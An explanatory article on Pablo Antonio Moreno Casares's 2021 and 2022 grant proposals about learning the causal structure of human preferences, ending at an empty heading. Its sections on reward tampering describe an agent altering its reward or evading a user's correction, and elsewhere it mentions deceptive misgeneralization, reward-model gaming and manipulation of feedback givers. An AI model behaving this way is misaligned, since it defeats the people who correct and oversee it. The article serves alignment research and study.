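# Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares's 2022 grant proposal on causal representation learning of human preferences

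## Learning human preferences, causal models and the November 2021 draft

In January 2022 Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares, then finishing a PhD in quantum algorithms, posted a grant proposal on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety research. He had written it for a call for AI alignment projects by the funder Open Philanthropy. It described four projects on whether an AI system can learn the causal structure of what people want, planned for a postdoc with Victor Veitch at the University of Chicago. He did not take up the postdoc.

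Moreno Casares set out much of the technical thinking behind the proposal in an earlier application, which he posted on LessWrong on 13 November 2021. He wrote that draft for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and FLI rejected it. Both documents build on value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want and acts on it, so nobody has to write the goal down in advance.

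### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

The best-known technique for value learning is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each situation, and the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of an agent that already acts well and tries to infer the agent's reward function.

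Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set is large and always includes the function that gives every situation a reward of zero, because any behaviour is then optimal. As a rule of thumb, they chose the function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer that a computer can find efficiently, but the evidence does not favour it over the other candidates.

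A woman who cycles to work every day may enjoy cycling, or she may be saving the bus fare. Either motive makes cycling her best choice, so a record of a thousand mornings can't distinguish between them. A system that inferred the wrong motive would predict her choices perfectly until the city made its buses free, because only then would the two motives lead to different choices.

### Causal models and where their variables come from

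Moreno Casares posted the 2021 draft, *A FLI postdoctoral grant application* (PabloAMC, 2021), under his forum name. In it, he proposed adding causal structure to preference learning. He hoped this would make the system more robust in new environments, easier to interpret, and able to learn from less human feedback.

The usual form for such structure is a structural causal model. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write it as one assignment for each variable:

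Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of Xᵢ. Uᵢ is noise, and fᵢ is the mechanism that turns PAᵢ and Uᵢ into a value of Xᵢ. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect gives a graph without loops.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, writes it do(x) and defines it as replacing the equation for X with the constant x, leaving every other equation alone, and finding the distribution of outcomes the altered model produces. Observing that X equals x is different from setting it to x. For example, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them will not stop the rain.

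Schölkopf and colleagues also use the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a confounder (a common cause, such as economic development) might drive both. Without further assumptions, all three explanations fit the figures equally well, but importing storks would raise the birth rate only under the first. Pearl calls a causal question identifiable, given some assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also imply the same answer. Neither the effect of storks on births nor what the cyclist will do when the buses are free is identifiable in this sense.

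The right causal model offers some protection when conditions change. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of altitude and average temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, so the overall data differ, but altitude affects temperature in about the same way in both. A model that represents this mechanism separately can reuse it in the other country. A model that instead represents the distribution of temperatures and predicts altitude from temperature might not be able to reuse either part. More generally, they hypothesize that small changes in the world usually alter only a few mechanisms. For preferences, the hope would be that a new situation changes only some of what a person wants, or how they pursue it, so the system can keep the rest of what it has learned.

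All of this assumes that someone has already defined the variables. A chat log contains only words, with no variable recording that the user wants a short answer. Causal representation learning aims to find high-level causal variables, and the relations between them, in raw data such as pixels or text. Formally, the learner sees only the observations X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where the S's are the causal variables and G is the function that mixes them. In a summer 2026 lecture, Magliacane (2026), *Causal Representation Learning*, divides the work into recovering the variables and then learning the graph that connects them. Without extra assumptions, the problem has infinitely many solutions, only one of them causal. Researchers narrow these down by restricting the equations or the mixing function, or by using paired observations, interventions or data over time. Even then, they typically recover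 the variables only up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. A causal approach to preferences therefore has to deal with this ambiguity in the variables as well as the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in rewards.

The field's other key term is "disentangled representation", which means a representation that keeps separate factors of the world in separate parts. For example, one number might represent an animal's fur and another the lighting. Researchers differ on how separate the factors must be. In much of the older work, they had to be statistically independent. Schölkopf and colleagues treat independence as the special case of a causal graph with no arrows. They allow factors to cause one another as long as each causal mechanism can change without affecting the others.

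### Incentives and reward tampering

Moreno Casares also drew on the causal incentives agenda, a research programme that uses causal graphs to work out what an agent has reason to do. Its main tool is the causal influence diagram. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a causal graph with three types of node: squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantity it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows into decisions show what the agent knows when it chooses.

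An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would raise its reward. On the diagram, this requires a directed path from a decision, through the event, to a diamond. An analyst can therefore use the diagram to rule out such a goal but not to prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another.

Everitt and colleagues applied the method to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the function itself, for instance by rewriting its code or corrupting the feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent leaves the function intact but feeds it false information. One of their hypothetical cases is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

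A small grid world shows how tampering with the reward function works. The intended task is to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. Two parameters, each either +1 or −1, set the reward for a diamond and for a rock. Their initial values are wrong, so the agent is rewarded for rocks. If the agent visits a square where the user stands, the user corrects the parameters. If it steps on the parameters' own squares, it flips their values. An optimal standard agent sets both to +1 and collects both diamonds and rocks.

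One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, even if that function later changes. But if the agent foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, it will still avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. If it instead plans as though its current function will govern all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds. In another design, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward as a fixed unknown and the user's input as evidence about it, so it goes to the user first.

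Moreno Casares classed an agent's manipulation of the person giving feedback as input tampering, whereas Everitt and colleagues classed interference with feedback as reward function tampering. The slip matters a little because the remedies differ. For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's whole history or from its beliefs about the state of the world, but history-based rewards do not in general stop an agent from replacing the reward function.

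### Finding an agent's incentives from its behaviour

Most of this earlier work assumed that the analyst starts with a readable causal graph. Moreno Casares thought that might be too much to assume, and the first half of the 2021 draft is about how to get one. He wanted a protocol that would use an agent's behaviour to recover its causal model of the world, its incentives and its final goal. The agent could be an AI system under inspection or a human from whom an AI system is learning. He suggested causal versions of inverse reinforcement learning as a project, and accepted that they might be more demanding than the ordinary kind.

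Observation alone will not generally reveal a causal graph, so the next problem was choosing which interventions to make. Giving the cyclist a week of free bus travel, for example, would reveal more than watching for another thousand mornings. Moreno Casares pointed to existing methods for choosing experiments on a limited budget and for learning from interventions whose targets are unknown, but he did not adapt them to preferences. He also saw that the recovered graph's nodes would be unnamed, much like the internal codes of a language model, and that somebody would still have to work out what each one meant.

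The last problem in this half is whether incentives found in one environment tell us anything about another. Here he turned to transportability, the question of whether a causal result from one setting carries over to a second where one can only observe. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, begin with a clinical trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well in both cities on people of the same age, the answer is

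P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The asterisk marks New York, x is the treatment, y the outcome and z an age group. The formula weights the effect in each age group from the Los Angeles experiment by that group's share of New York's population.

In an invented example closer to preferences, the developers of an AI assistant shorten its answers at random and find that a shortened answer pleases 20% of novices and 80% of experts. In an audience split evenly between the two, it pleases 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%. They then release the assistant to an audience that is 90% experts. The formula gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 80% = 74% for this audience, with no new experiment. Using the original 50% would have underestimated the result by 24 percentage points.

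The calculation assumes that novices and experts in the new audience respond as their counterparts did in the old one. Pearl and Bareinboim show how easily this kind of assumption fails when the groups are defined by a proxy. Suppose the developers had recorded only whether users write in jargon, and that jargon doesn't affect the response once expertise is known. If 80% of jargon users in the first audience are experts, shortening pleases 68% of them. In a second audience, full of students copying phrases from textbooks, only 30% of jargon users might be experts, and the figure would drop to 38% even though experts and novices each respond as before.

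Pearl and Bareinboim decide such cases in general by adding nodes, labelled S, to the causal diagram, pointing to every mechanism that may differ between the two settings. An effect is transportable exactly when the rules of the do-calculus, an algebra for expressions containing do(x), can turn it into a form where S appears only in terms without a "do". Those terms can be estimated from observations in the new setting, and the rest from the old experiments. Pearl extends the idea to several source populations by splitting the wanted relation into parts and carrying each over from whichever study permits it. Moreno Casares cited both theorems and argued that a system would be safe if one could prove that the agent's incentives stay aligned after deployment.

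The theorems apply only once somebody has drawn the diagram and decided where the S nodes go, and the draft has no worked example of an incentive written as an effect of this kind. They also help least when preferences change. If experts no longer like short answers, the mechanism that produces satisfaction has changed, and the old 80% figure is useless. The developers can still learn the new figure by observing the new audience, if nothing confounds answer length with satisfaction. If something does, Pearl and Bareinboim show that the effect is not transportable.

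### Designing an agent with suitable incentives

The second half of the draft covers the designer's side. Because nobody can observe preferences directly, Moreno Casares suggested starting the agent off with an explicit graph in which one node stands for what the human wants, and then giving it an incentive to refine that node. Direct learning, described above, provides such an incentive because the agent gains from making the user's input more informative. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could do this unpleasantly, through forceful interrogation. They also point out that the designer has to specify how a person's preferences show up in the data, because the true reward is never observed and the agent cannot learn that link within the model. Specifying the link is close to the original problem of learning preferences.

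Moreno Casares proposed two ways to fill in the preference node. One was to adapt cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns a human's reward while interacting with them. The other was to extract causal representations from language, where people sometimes express what they want more clearly than they do through their actions. He thought both approaches needed features that were necessary, sufficient and disentangled, and he took his methods from Wang and Jordan's *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021).

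Their first method, CAUSAL-REP, looks for features that are necessary and sufficient causes of a label. In photographs that people have labelled "dog", a dog's face is sufficient for the label, while grass in the background merely tends to accompany it. The algorithm first estimates the hidden common cause that makes parts of the input vary together. It then searches for features that maximise a lower bound on the probability of being a necessary and sufficient cause, and finally trains a predictor on those features alone. (The draft has the hidden cause feeding into the final predictor, which Wang and Jordan specifically avoid, since nothing guarantees that its link to the label will hold elsewhere.)

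On Kindle reviews, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.850 at predicting sentiment in familiar data and 0.468 on a test set built to differ from it. CAUSAL-REP scored 0.618 and 0.572, so it was more stable but much less accurate on familiar data. If the genuine feature and the spurious one coincide perfectly in training, CAUSAL-REP captures neither. This limit matters for learning preferences, because the two features coincide in this way in the cyclist's thousand mornings.

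The second method is a test for disentanglement. Wang and Jordan use Suter and colleagues' causal definition, under which features are disentangled if none of them causally affects another, though a hidden common cause may still make them correlate. They prove that disentangled features have independent support, meaning that the range of values one feature can take does not depend on the values of the others. On a scatter plot, two such features fill a rectangle. The proof assumes that the common cause can make some values rarer but not impossible, a condition called positivity.

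Their toy example has one feature running from 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 2. If the pair is replaced with its sum and difference, the possible values no longer fill a rectangle, because a sum of 4 forces the difference to be 0 and a sum of 1 forces it to be 1. The independence-of-support score measures the distance between the region a representation's features actually occupy and the full box they would occupy if every combination were possible, so a score of zero means they fill the box. Developers can add the score as a penalty when they train a model.

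Moreno Casares pointed out that the theorem holds in only one direction, though he credited it to Suter and colleagues. Given positivity, a representation that fails the test is entangled, but one that passes may be entangled too. Suppose expertise makes people more likely to want short answers, while some novices want them and some experts do not. All four combinations occur, so the box is full and the score is zero, even though one feature causes the other. As a partial substitute for the converse, Wang and Jordan prove that, under several further conditions, any two representations with independent support match up to the order of their features and a transformation of each feature.

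The definition also suits the draft's aim poorly, a problem Moreno Casares did not raise. He wanted to learn how preferences depend on one another and on circumstances. Wang and Jordan count features as disentangled only if no such dependence exists among them, so if one preference limits the range of another, a penalty on the score would push a model away from the structure he wanted to learn. His own reason for wanting disentanglement was narrower and still holds. If a system spreads a person's preferences over several nodes, it is very hard to check that the system has no incentive to influence any of them.

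Moreno Casares introduced the draft as a collection of "half-baked research ideas, rather than well-grounded research projects". He warned that he was not an expert on causal models and might have made important technical or strategic errors, and he asked readers to point them out.

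## The 2022 proposal: its argument and four planned projects

### The call for proposals

In its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Open Philanthropy offered grants of up to $1 million over at most two years for work with deep learning systems. The request had four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback on tasks that people struggle to judge, interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), and truthful and honest AI. Applicants had two to five pages to describe their planned steps, the results they hoped for and how those results would reduce the risk. Open Philanthropy moved the deadline from 10 to 17 January 2022. LessWrong's *Causality* page dates Moreno Casares's post to 11 January.

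Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote the call's account of the risks, listed several ways that training on human feedback could fail. The closest to Moreno Casares's concern was "competent misgeneralization", in which a system receives plenty of good reward signals and behaves well throughout training, but in a new context keeps its abilities and pursues an undesirable objective. They separately described "deceptive misgeneralization", in which a system behaves well in training so that its developers will deploy it. A better model of what people want might help a system that has misunderstood them, but it would not prevent deception by a system that already understands them.

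Moreno Casares did not tie the posted proposal to any one of the four directions. It was closest to human feedback and interpretability. However, Open Philanthropy mainly wanted interpretability researchers to reverse-engineer neural networks, whereas he wanted to train models whose variables would be readable from the start.

### From value learning to causal preferences

Moreno Casares began *An Open Philanthropy grant proposal* with two limits of value learning. Working out what people want is hard, and it solves only outer alignment, which means giving the training process the right goal. Inner alignment means that the trained system actually adopts that goal. He treated this as a robustness problem, because a system may learn something that matches the true objective in training but differs from it elsewhere. He concluded that solving both problems requires a way of inferring preferences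 that works in new situations.

Such a method might still leave the inner problem unsolved. In a typical setup, one model learns the reward and a separate policy learns to earn it. Suppose a cleaning robot trains only in homes where all the dirt is in the kitchen. A policy of always heading for the kitchen would earn the full reward in training, even with a flawless reward model, but would fail in a home with a muddy hallway. The reward model could help only if the robot consulted it when choosing what to do, or continued training. Moreno Casares did not say which arrangement he intended.

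His next step concerned the AI's own effects. A system that acts on what it has learned changes the world it learned from, so its model of preferences has to survive those changes. To take an invented example, suppose the developers of an AI assistant fit a reward model of the form

reward = a × correctness + b × length

Correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. People care only about correctness, so the right weights are a = 1 and b = 0. But in the training data, every correct answer is long and every wrong answer is short. People score the correct answers 1 and the wrong ones 0. The model scores them a + b and 0 respectively, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

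If training settles on a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the model scores a long wrong answer 0.8 and a short correct one 0.2. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to pad its answers, which would break the correlation between length and correctness that made the model look accurate.

Moreno Casares held that confusing what people care about with what merely correlates with it causes Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. That explains some cases, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and mistaking correlation for causation is only one of them. Another is measurement error, because picking the highest-scoring of many answers tends to select one whose score is too high, even if the score measures the right thing.

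He then argued that non-causal representations are "almost certainly doomed to fail" outside the conditions they were trained in, so a causal representation of preferences is probably necessary. There was good evidence that ordinary models do badly under distribution shift. He cited WILDS, a benchmark of realistic shifts by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021). In one of its tasks, a model learns to spot tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, and its accuracy falls from 93.2% to 70.3% when it is tested on slides from a new hospital.

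He also cited *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), in which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed how extra information can make a system that learns by copying people perform worse. In their example, a car's dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A system copying the driver can predict the braking very well from the light alone, without attending to pedestrians. Once the system is driving, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it can't use the light to decide when to brake.

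De Haan and colleagues pointed to the same pattern in earlier results from simulated driving. A model given past frames predicted the expert's actions better than one given only the present frame, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 compared with 0.989. But it averaged 6.49 collisions compared with 3.38, though both collision counts varied widely. The past frames had the same role as the brake light, because what a driver did a moment ago usually predicts what the driver does next.

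There was much less evidence that causal methods would do better. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022), which Veitch wrote with Zihao Wang later that year, covers methods that try to keep only the features whose role stays constant across settings. Each improves robustness in some situations, but none consistently beats ordinary training on real-world benchmarks. These methods do not learn a full causal graph, so their results do not refute Moreno Casares. However, they were closely related to what he proposed, and developers had already tested them.

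The last step was the claim that human preferences have a causal structure which a system could learn. That structure could be how wants and beliefs produce behaviour, as when the cyclist rides to work because she wants to save money and believes the bus is expensive. It could also be how features of the world produce satisfaction, as when an answer pleases someone because it is correct. Moreno Casares assumed that causal models can approximate human theory of mind (people's understanding of one another's thoughts and wants), which fits the first meaning. He also hoped to distinguish what people care about from what merely correlates with it, and this fits the second. To study the first, a researcher would change the cyclist's beliefs or her bus fare; to study the second, the researcher would change the answers people see.

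### Expected gains and admitted weaknesses

The main benefit Moreno Casares expected was robustness. He also expected the learned preferences to be easier to interpret, because disentangled features might correspond to concepts that people have words for. A person could then see which part the system had learned incorrectly and correct it. Wang and Jordan agree that entangled features are hard to interpret, but separating features does not guarantee that each one will be meaningful to a person. He also hoped that an explicit causal model would let researchers analyse an agent's instrumental goals with the diagrams developed to study reward tampering, or design agents with better incentives.

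He estimated the chance that these techniques would become an important component of future general, agentic systems as "at least 25% but with a lot of uncertainty". If they did, he hoped they would be easy to repurpose for value learning. He gave no probability that they would work on preferences.

He also thought failure would be informative, because if causal representation learning modelled the world well but not preferences, value learning would most likely be doomed. A single postdoc could hardly have shown that, since an early failure might only reflect immature methods.

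The first weakness he admitted was that, even with the right causal model, computing answers from it generally becomes intractable as the model grows. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion (2³⁰) combinations, and in the worst case a calculation has to go through all of them. He pointed to neural models by Zečević and colleagues that partly avoid this problem for questions about interventions. He also hoped that neural causal models would escape what the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that general methods which exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise.

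As a compromise, he suggested that a system could use the demanding causal methods in new situations and less demanding ones the rest of the time, but the system would then have to recognise when a situation is new. In the correctness-and-length example, the first short correct answer is new only because it combines two familiar values. A model that relied on length would treat it like any other short answer and would not switch to the causal methods.

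Moreno Casares conceded that causal representation learning techniques did not reach state-of-the-art performance on most supervised learning tasks, but pointed out that prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf, were backing the field. Their interest is some evidence that the field is promising in general, but little evidence that it will work for preferences in particular.

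The assumption about theory of mind may be the most serious weakness. Moreno Casares called it strong and thought the causal models might have to allow for psychological biases. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's biases from their preferences. For example, someone who perfectly maximises a reward R acts the same as someone who perfectly minimises −R. Favouring simple explanations in general does not solve this problem. A causal model of the person would therefore need assumptions about how people err, which Moreno Casares left to psychology.

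### Repeating the Atari experiments

The first project was to repeat a well-known experiment on learning from human judgements, this time with causal representations. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without giving them a reward function. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices with the formula

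P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the network's predicted rewards for the two clips, summed over their frames. The agent trained on the predicted reward while the person kept comparing new clips.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on seven Atari games with 5,500 human comparisons each. They blacked out the on-screen score, which could otherwise have worked like the brake light. On most games, agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of comparisons generated automatically from the true score. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained by a comparable method on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level. The method could also teach behaviour for which no score existed.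 A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had been trained only on early play, and its predictions were wrong for later play. Moreno Casares wanted to prevent this kind of failure, but continuing to collect comparisons during training was already a simple remedy. A causal reward model would have to outperform this remedy or match it with fewer comparisons.

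Moreno Casares planned to compare the system's performance with the original paper's results, then modify the games and see whether the system could reuse what it had learned when people's feedback changed the objective. If that worked, he would move on to cases known to cause inner alignment problems. He did not describe any of the modifications, but one possibility would be to swap the colours of the bricks in Breakout, where different rows are worth different numbers of points. A reward model that had learned to value bricks by colour rather than position would then assign them the wrong values.

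Moreno Casares did not choose an algorithm either, and referred only to techniques in the literature. Schölkopf and colleagues, from whom he took his definition of causal representation learning, had written a review and a research agenda, so there was no standard method to adopt. It is also unclear whether the causal model would describe the game, the person's judgements or both. An agent's moves are interventions on the game, which he saw as an advantage of reinforcement learning. But they rarely change one feature of a clip while holding the rest fixed, which is necessary to find out what the person is responding to.

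### Separating features that occur together

In the second project, Moreno Casares wanted to use active learning, in which the system chooses its own questions, to separate features that are correlated in human data or behaviour. In the correctness-and-length example, this step would fix the model. Suppose people compare answers instead of scoring them, and choose a long correct answer over a short wrong one 73% of the time. Under Christiano and colleagues' formula, this implies a + b = 1, so again the data determine only the sum of a and b.

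The developers can then ask people to compare two correct answers that differ only in length. If b = 0.8, people should choose the longer one exp(0.8) / (exp(0.8) + 1) = 69% of the time. If they choose it only half the time, b must be 0 and a must be 1. A hundred comparisons have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the developers could easily tell 69% from 50%.

The developers needed the new comparisons to find the right weights, because no representation of the original data, causal or otherwise, would have been enough. They also had to suspect that length was a factor before they could vary it, and they had to change it without changing anything else. Cutting an answer in half usually removes some of its content, so people might prefer the longer version for the detail.

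Christiano and colleagues had already tried a form of active learning. They trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random. It could also fail in the length example if every model had learned a high value of b, so that they all agreed. And if the assistant never produced a short correct answer, there would be no such answer to ask people about.

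A closer precedent is the work of De Haan and colleagues, who trained a single policy that could work with any subset of the input features, then used interventions to find the right subset. With 20 features there are 2²⁰ subsets, about a million, so they did not test each one separately. They either asked an expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagreed, or ran the policies and observed how much reward they earned. The second option isn't available when the reward itself has to be learned, so a version for preferences would have to rely on asking people questions.

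Moreno Casares mentioned "active learning-like or other kinds of interactive techniques" but did not say whether the system would edit answers, alter games or put hypothetical cases to people. He also did not set a measure of success, such as the number of comparisons needed to tell two features apart.

### Matching behaviour with language

The third project, which Moreno Casares thought the most challenging, was to extract causal representations from both behaviour and language and match them. He suggested using descriptions of people playing video games. The ultimate aim was a system that could explain in plain language why a player took some actions and not others.

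He saw that unsupervised learning, which uses raw data without labels, would often not be enough. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that it cannot recover disentangled factors without further assumptions about the models and the data. For example, if two independent factors z₁ and z₂ each follow a standard bell curve, then the mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. A model built on the mixtures can generate the same data as one built on the original factors, so it is impossible to tell from the data which model uses the original factors.

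They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. They found that the random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels.

In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2020), Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues trained over 52,000 models and found that labelling 0.01% to 0.5% of the data was enough to select good ones, even when the labels were imprecise or incomplete. Moreno Casares took this as a sign that weak supervision would be enough. But the labels in that study gave the values of known factors in simple images, such as an object's shape or position, and nobody has a comparable list of factors for human preferences.

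*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, another 2020 paper, may suit the problem better, though he did not cite it. Locatello, Poole and colleagues used pairs of images in which only some factors differed, just as two answers can differ only in length. It was enough for the learner to know how many factors had changed, without knowing which ones.

Even two good representations would be hard to match. Causal representation learning usually leaves the order of the variables open, so ten features from behaviour and ten from language could pair up in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Recordings of players with commentary would narrow this down if the commentary is accurate, but people are often wrong about why they choose things. In a study reported in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost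 pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position as a reason. A system trained on such explanations might learn to give plausible reasons instead of true ones, and Moreno Casares did not propose a way to tell the difference.

### Training agents with suitable incentives

Moreno Casares described the fourth project in a single sentence. He planned to build on work by Everitt and colleagues and look for ways to design and train agents whose incentives suit the particular feedback tampering problem. He did not name a type of tampering, an environment or a test.

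This project would also have needed a more accurate learned causal graph than the other three, because an analyst can rule out an incentive only where arrows are absent. An extra arrow may lead the analyst to worry about an incentive that doesn't exist. If the graph lacks an arrow from the assistant's answers to the user's preferences, the analyst may wrongly conclude that the assistant has no incentive to manipulate those preferences. A graph could predict people's choices well on average and still lack that arrow, especially if the training data came from an assistant that had never tried to change anyone's mind.

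## Forum feedback and the grant decisions of 2022

Moreno Casares asked readers of the 2022 proposal what he had overlooked. Ilya Shpitser and Koen Holtman, who both knew the related research, commented on LessWrong.

### Shpitser's objections

Shpitser is a causal inference researcher at Johns Hopkins University. He did his PhD under Judea Pearl, according to his VideoLectures profile, *Ilya Shpitser*. The LessWrong page *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies* contains his side of the exchange and his comments on his group's papers on causal models.

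Shpitser thought the term "causal representation learning" was too vague because the review by Schölkopf and colleagues uses it for several problems that he considered fairly unrelated. Moreno Casares agreed. He said he mostly meant learning causal variables and using them in reinforcement learning, and perhaps also causal discovery, which means finding the graph that connects known variables. His answer narrowed the topic but still combined separate tasks, since a method that finds good variables in pixels may not help find the causal links between them.

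Shpitser also advised him to read classical causal inference, saying that people working on causality in machine learning often reinvented it, often badly. Moreno Casares replied that this was probably true and that he would have a lot to catch up on if he got the grant.

Shpitser considers a problem causal when there is a gap between the distribution a researcher has data on and a larger one the researcher wants to know about. Suppose an AI assistant gives long answers to experts and short ones to novices. The developers know how each group rates the answers it gets, but they want to know how each would rate the other kind. Predicting more ratings of the same kind from the same users would be an ordinary statistical problem. Shpitser warned that many problems look causal but turn out not to be, at least in any interesting way, once someone formalizes them properly.

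Moreno Casares asked for examples. Shpitser named classical prediction, much of algorithmic fairness, and classical reinforcement learning, which has no confounding. (The agent chooses its actions from the state it observes, so nothing hidden influences both the action and the reward.) He counted domain adaptation and covariate shift as causal, and both deal with distribution shift, the main problem the proposal addresses. The proposal therefore passes Shpitser's test in general, but the first project passes only in part, because predicting which Atari clip a person will prefer is classical prediction until the games or the agent's behaviour change.

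Moreno Casares had also argued that a causal view could be useful because AI will probably bring changes that nobody has foreseen. Shpitser answered that predicting something without data is more or less impossible with the tools of data science: "You have no data!" Moreno Casares agreed, saying he had been inaccurate and had meant transportability, which he hoped would help in new situations where people's preferences could change.

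This considerably narrowed the proposal's aim of making learned preferences as robust as possible to any change, because transportability requires someone to specify which mechanisms may differ.

### Whether unobserved preferences are a confounder

Moreno Casares gave Shpitser one more reason to treat value learning as causal. Nobody can observe human preferences, so he thought they could act as a confounder, as in Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim's *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2020). That paper examines what happens when a system copies an expert without knowing the reward, and the expert can see something the system can't.

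In their main example, drones film cars on a highway, and a system learns to drive from the footage. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also uses. In a simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1. Z stands for the positions and speeds, L for the tail light and X for the driver's acceleration. The reward is 1 if an odd number of these three variables equal 1, and 0 otherwise.

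The driver sees both Z and L, so he can always choose the X that earns a reward of 1. But L is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of Z, so in the footage his choices look like coin flips. A system that copies them also chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average, which is the most any rule based on Z alone can earn.

The tail light is a confounder because it affects both the action and the reward. Zhang and colleagues show that if it affected only the action, the system could copy how the driver responds to Z and do as well as the driver. Copying also works if the system has all the inputs the expert used and no hidden common cause links the expert's action to anything else.

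The reward is hidden in all these cases, including the ones where copying works, so being unobservable is not enough to make preferences a confounder. The hidden reward does, however, prevent anyone from working out from the data how well a given policy would perform.

Preferences do act as confounders if they vary and affect both what people do and how well it turns out for them. Suppose half of an assistant's users want short answers, half want long ones, and each user chooses the length. Everyone is pleased. The developers see that short answers pleased 100% of the people who received them, so they make all answers short, and then only 50% of users are pleased. The users' preferences play the same role as the tail light, because each user knows what they want and the developers do not.

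The woman who cycles to work is different because her motive is the same every morning, and something that never varies cannot produce a correlation. Preferences would be a confounder if a researcher compared many commuters to learn how much people enjoy cycling, because those who love it cycle more and also enjoy it more. They would not be a confounder if the researcher studied how cycling affects spending on bus fares, which depends on how people travel and not on why.

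Moreno Casares's argument therefore applies best to records of what people choose for themselves. It applies much less to his first project, because the system in Christiano and colleagues' method decides which clips people compare. Researchers later studied a related problem, confounding by users' objectives in reward models.

Even where preferences are confounders, Zhang and colleagues solved a different problem from Moreno Casares's. Their method matches an expert's results without learning what the expert wants, and someone has to supply the causal diagram. Given a diagram, the method can show which inputs to ignore. In another version of the highway example, the system could also see whether a car to the left was braking. That car's driver reacted to the tail light too, and the weather affected both the braking and the reward. A system that used this extra information produced a reward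 distribution at a distance of 0.2937 from the expert's, while one that ignored it came within 0.0018.

If no choice of inputs is good enough, a system may still be able to use a surrogate, a measured variable through which the action has all of its effect on the reward. For example, if answers please users only by helping them finish a task, an assistant could try to match the rate at which users finish their tasks when they choose the answers themselves. It would need to work out how its answers affect that rate, but could do this without observing how pleased users are.

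*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) allows for both hidden factors that only the expert sees and hidden noise that even the expert can't see. A user's wish for a short answer would be an example of the first, because the user knows about it. A bad mood would be an example of the second if it affected both the user's choice and the rating without the user noticing, as it might. The paper's algorithm outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks, but it too learns to imitate people, not to work out what they want.

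### Holtman's question

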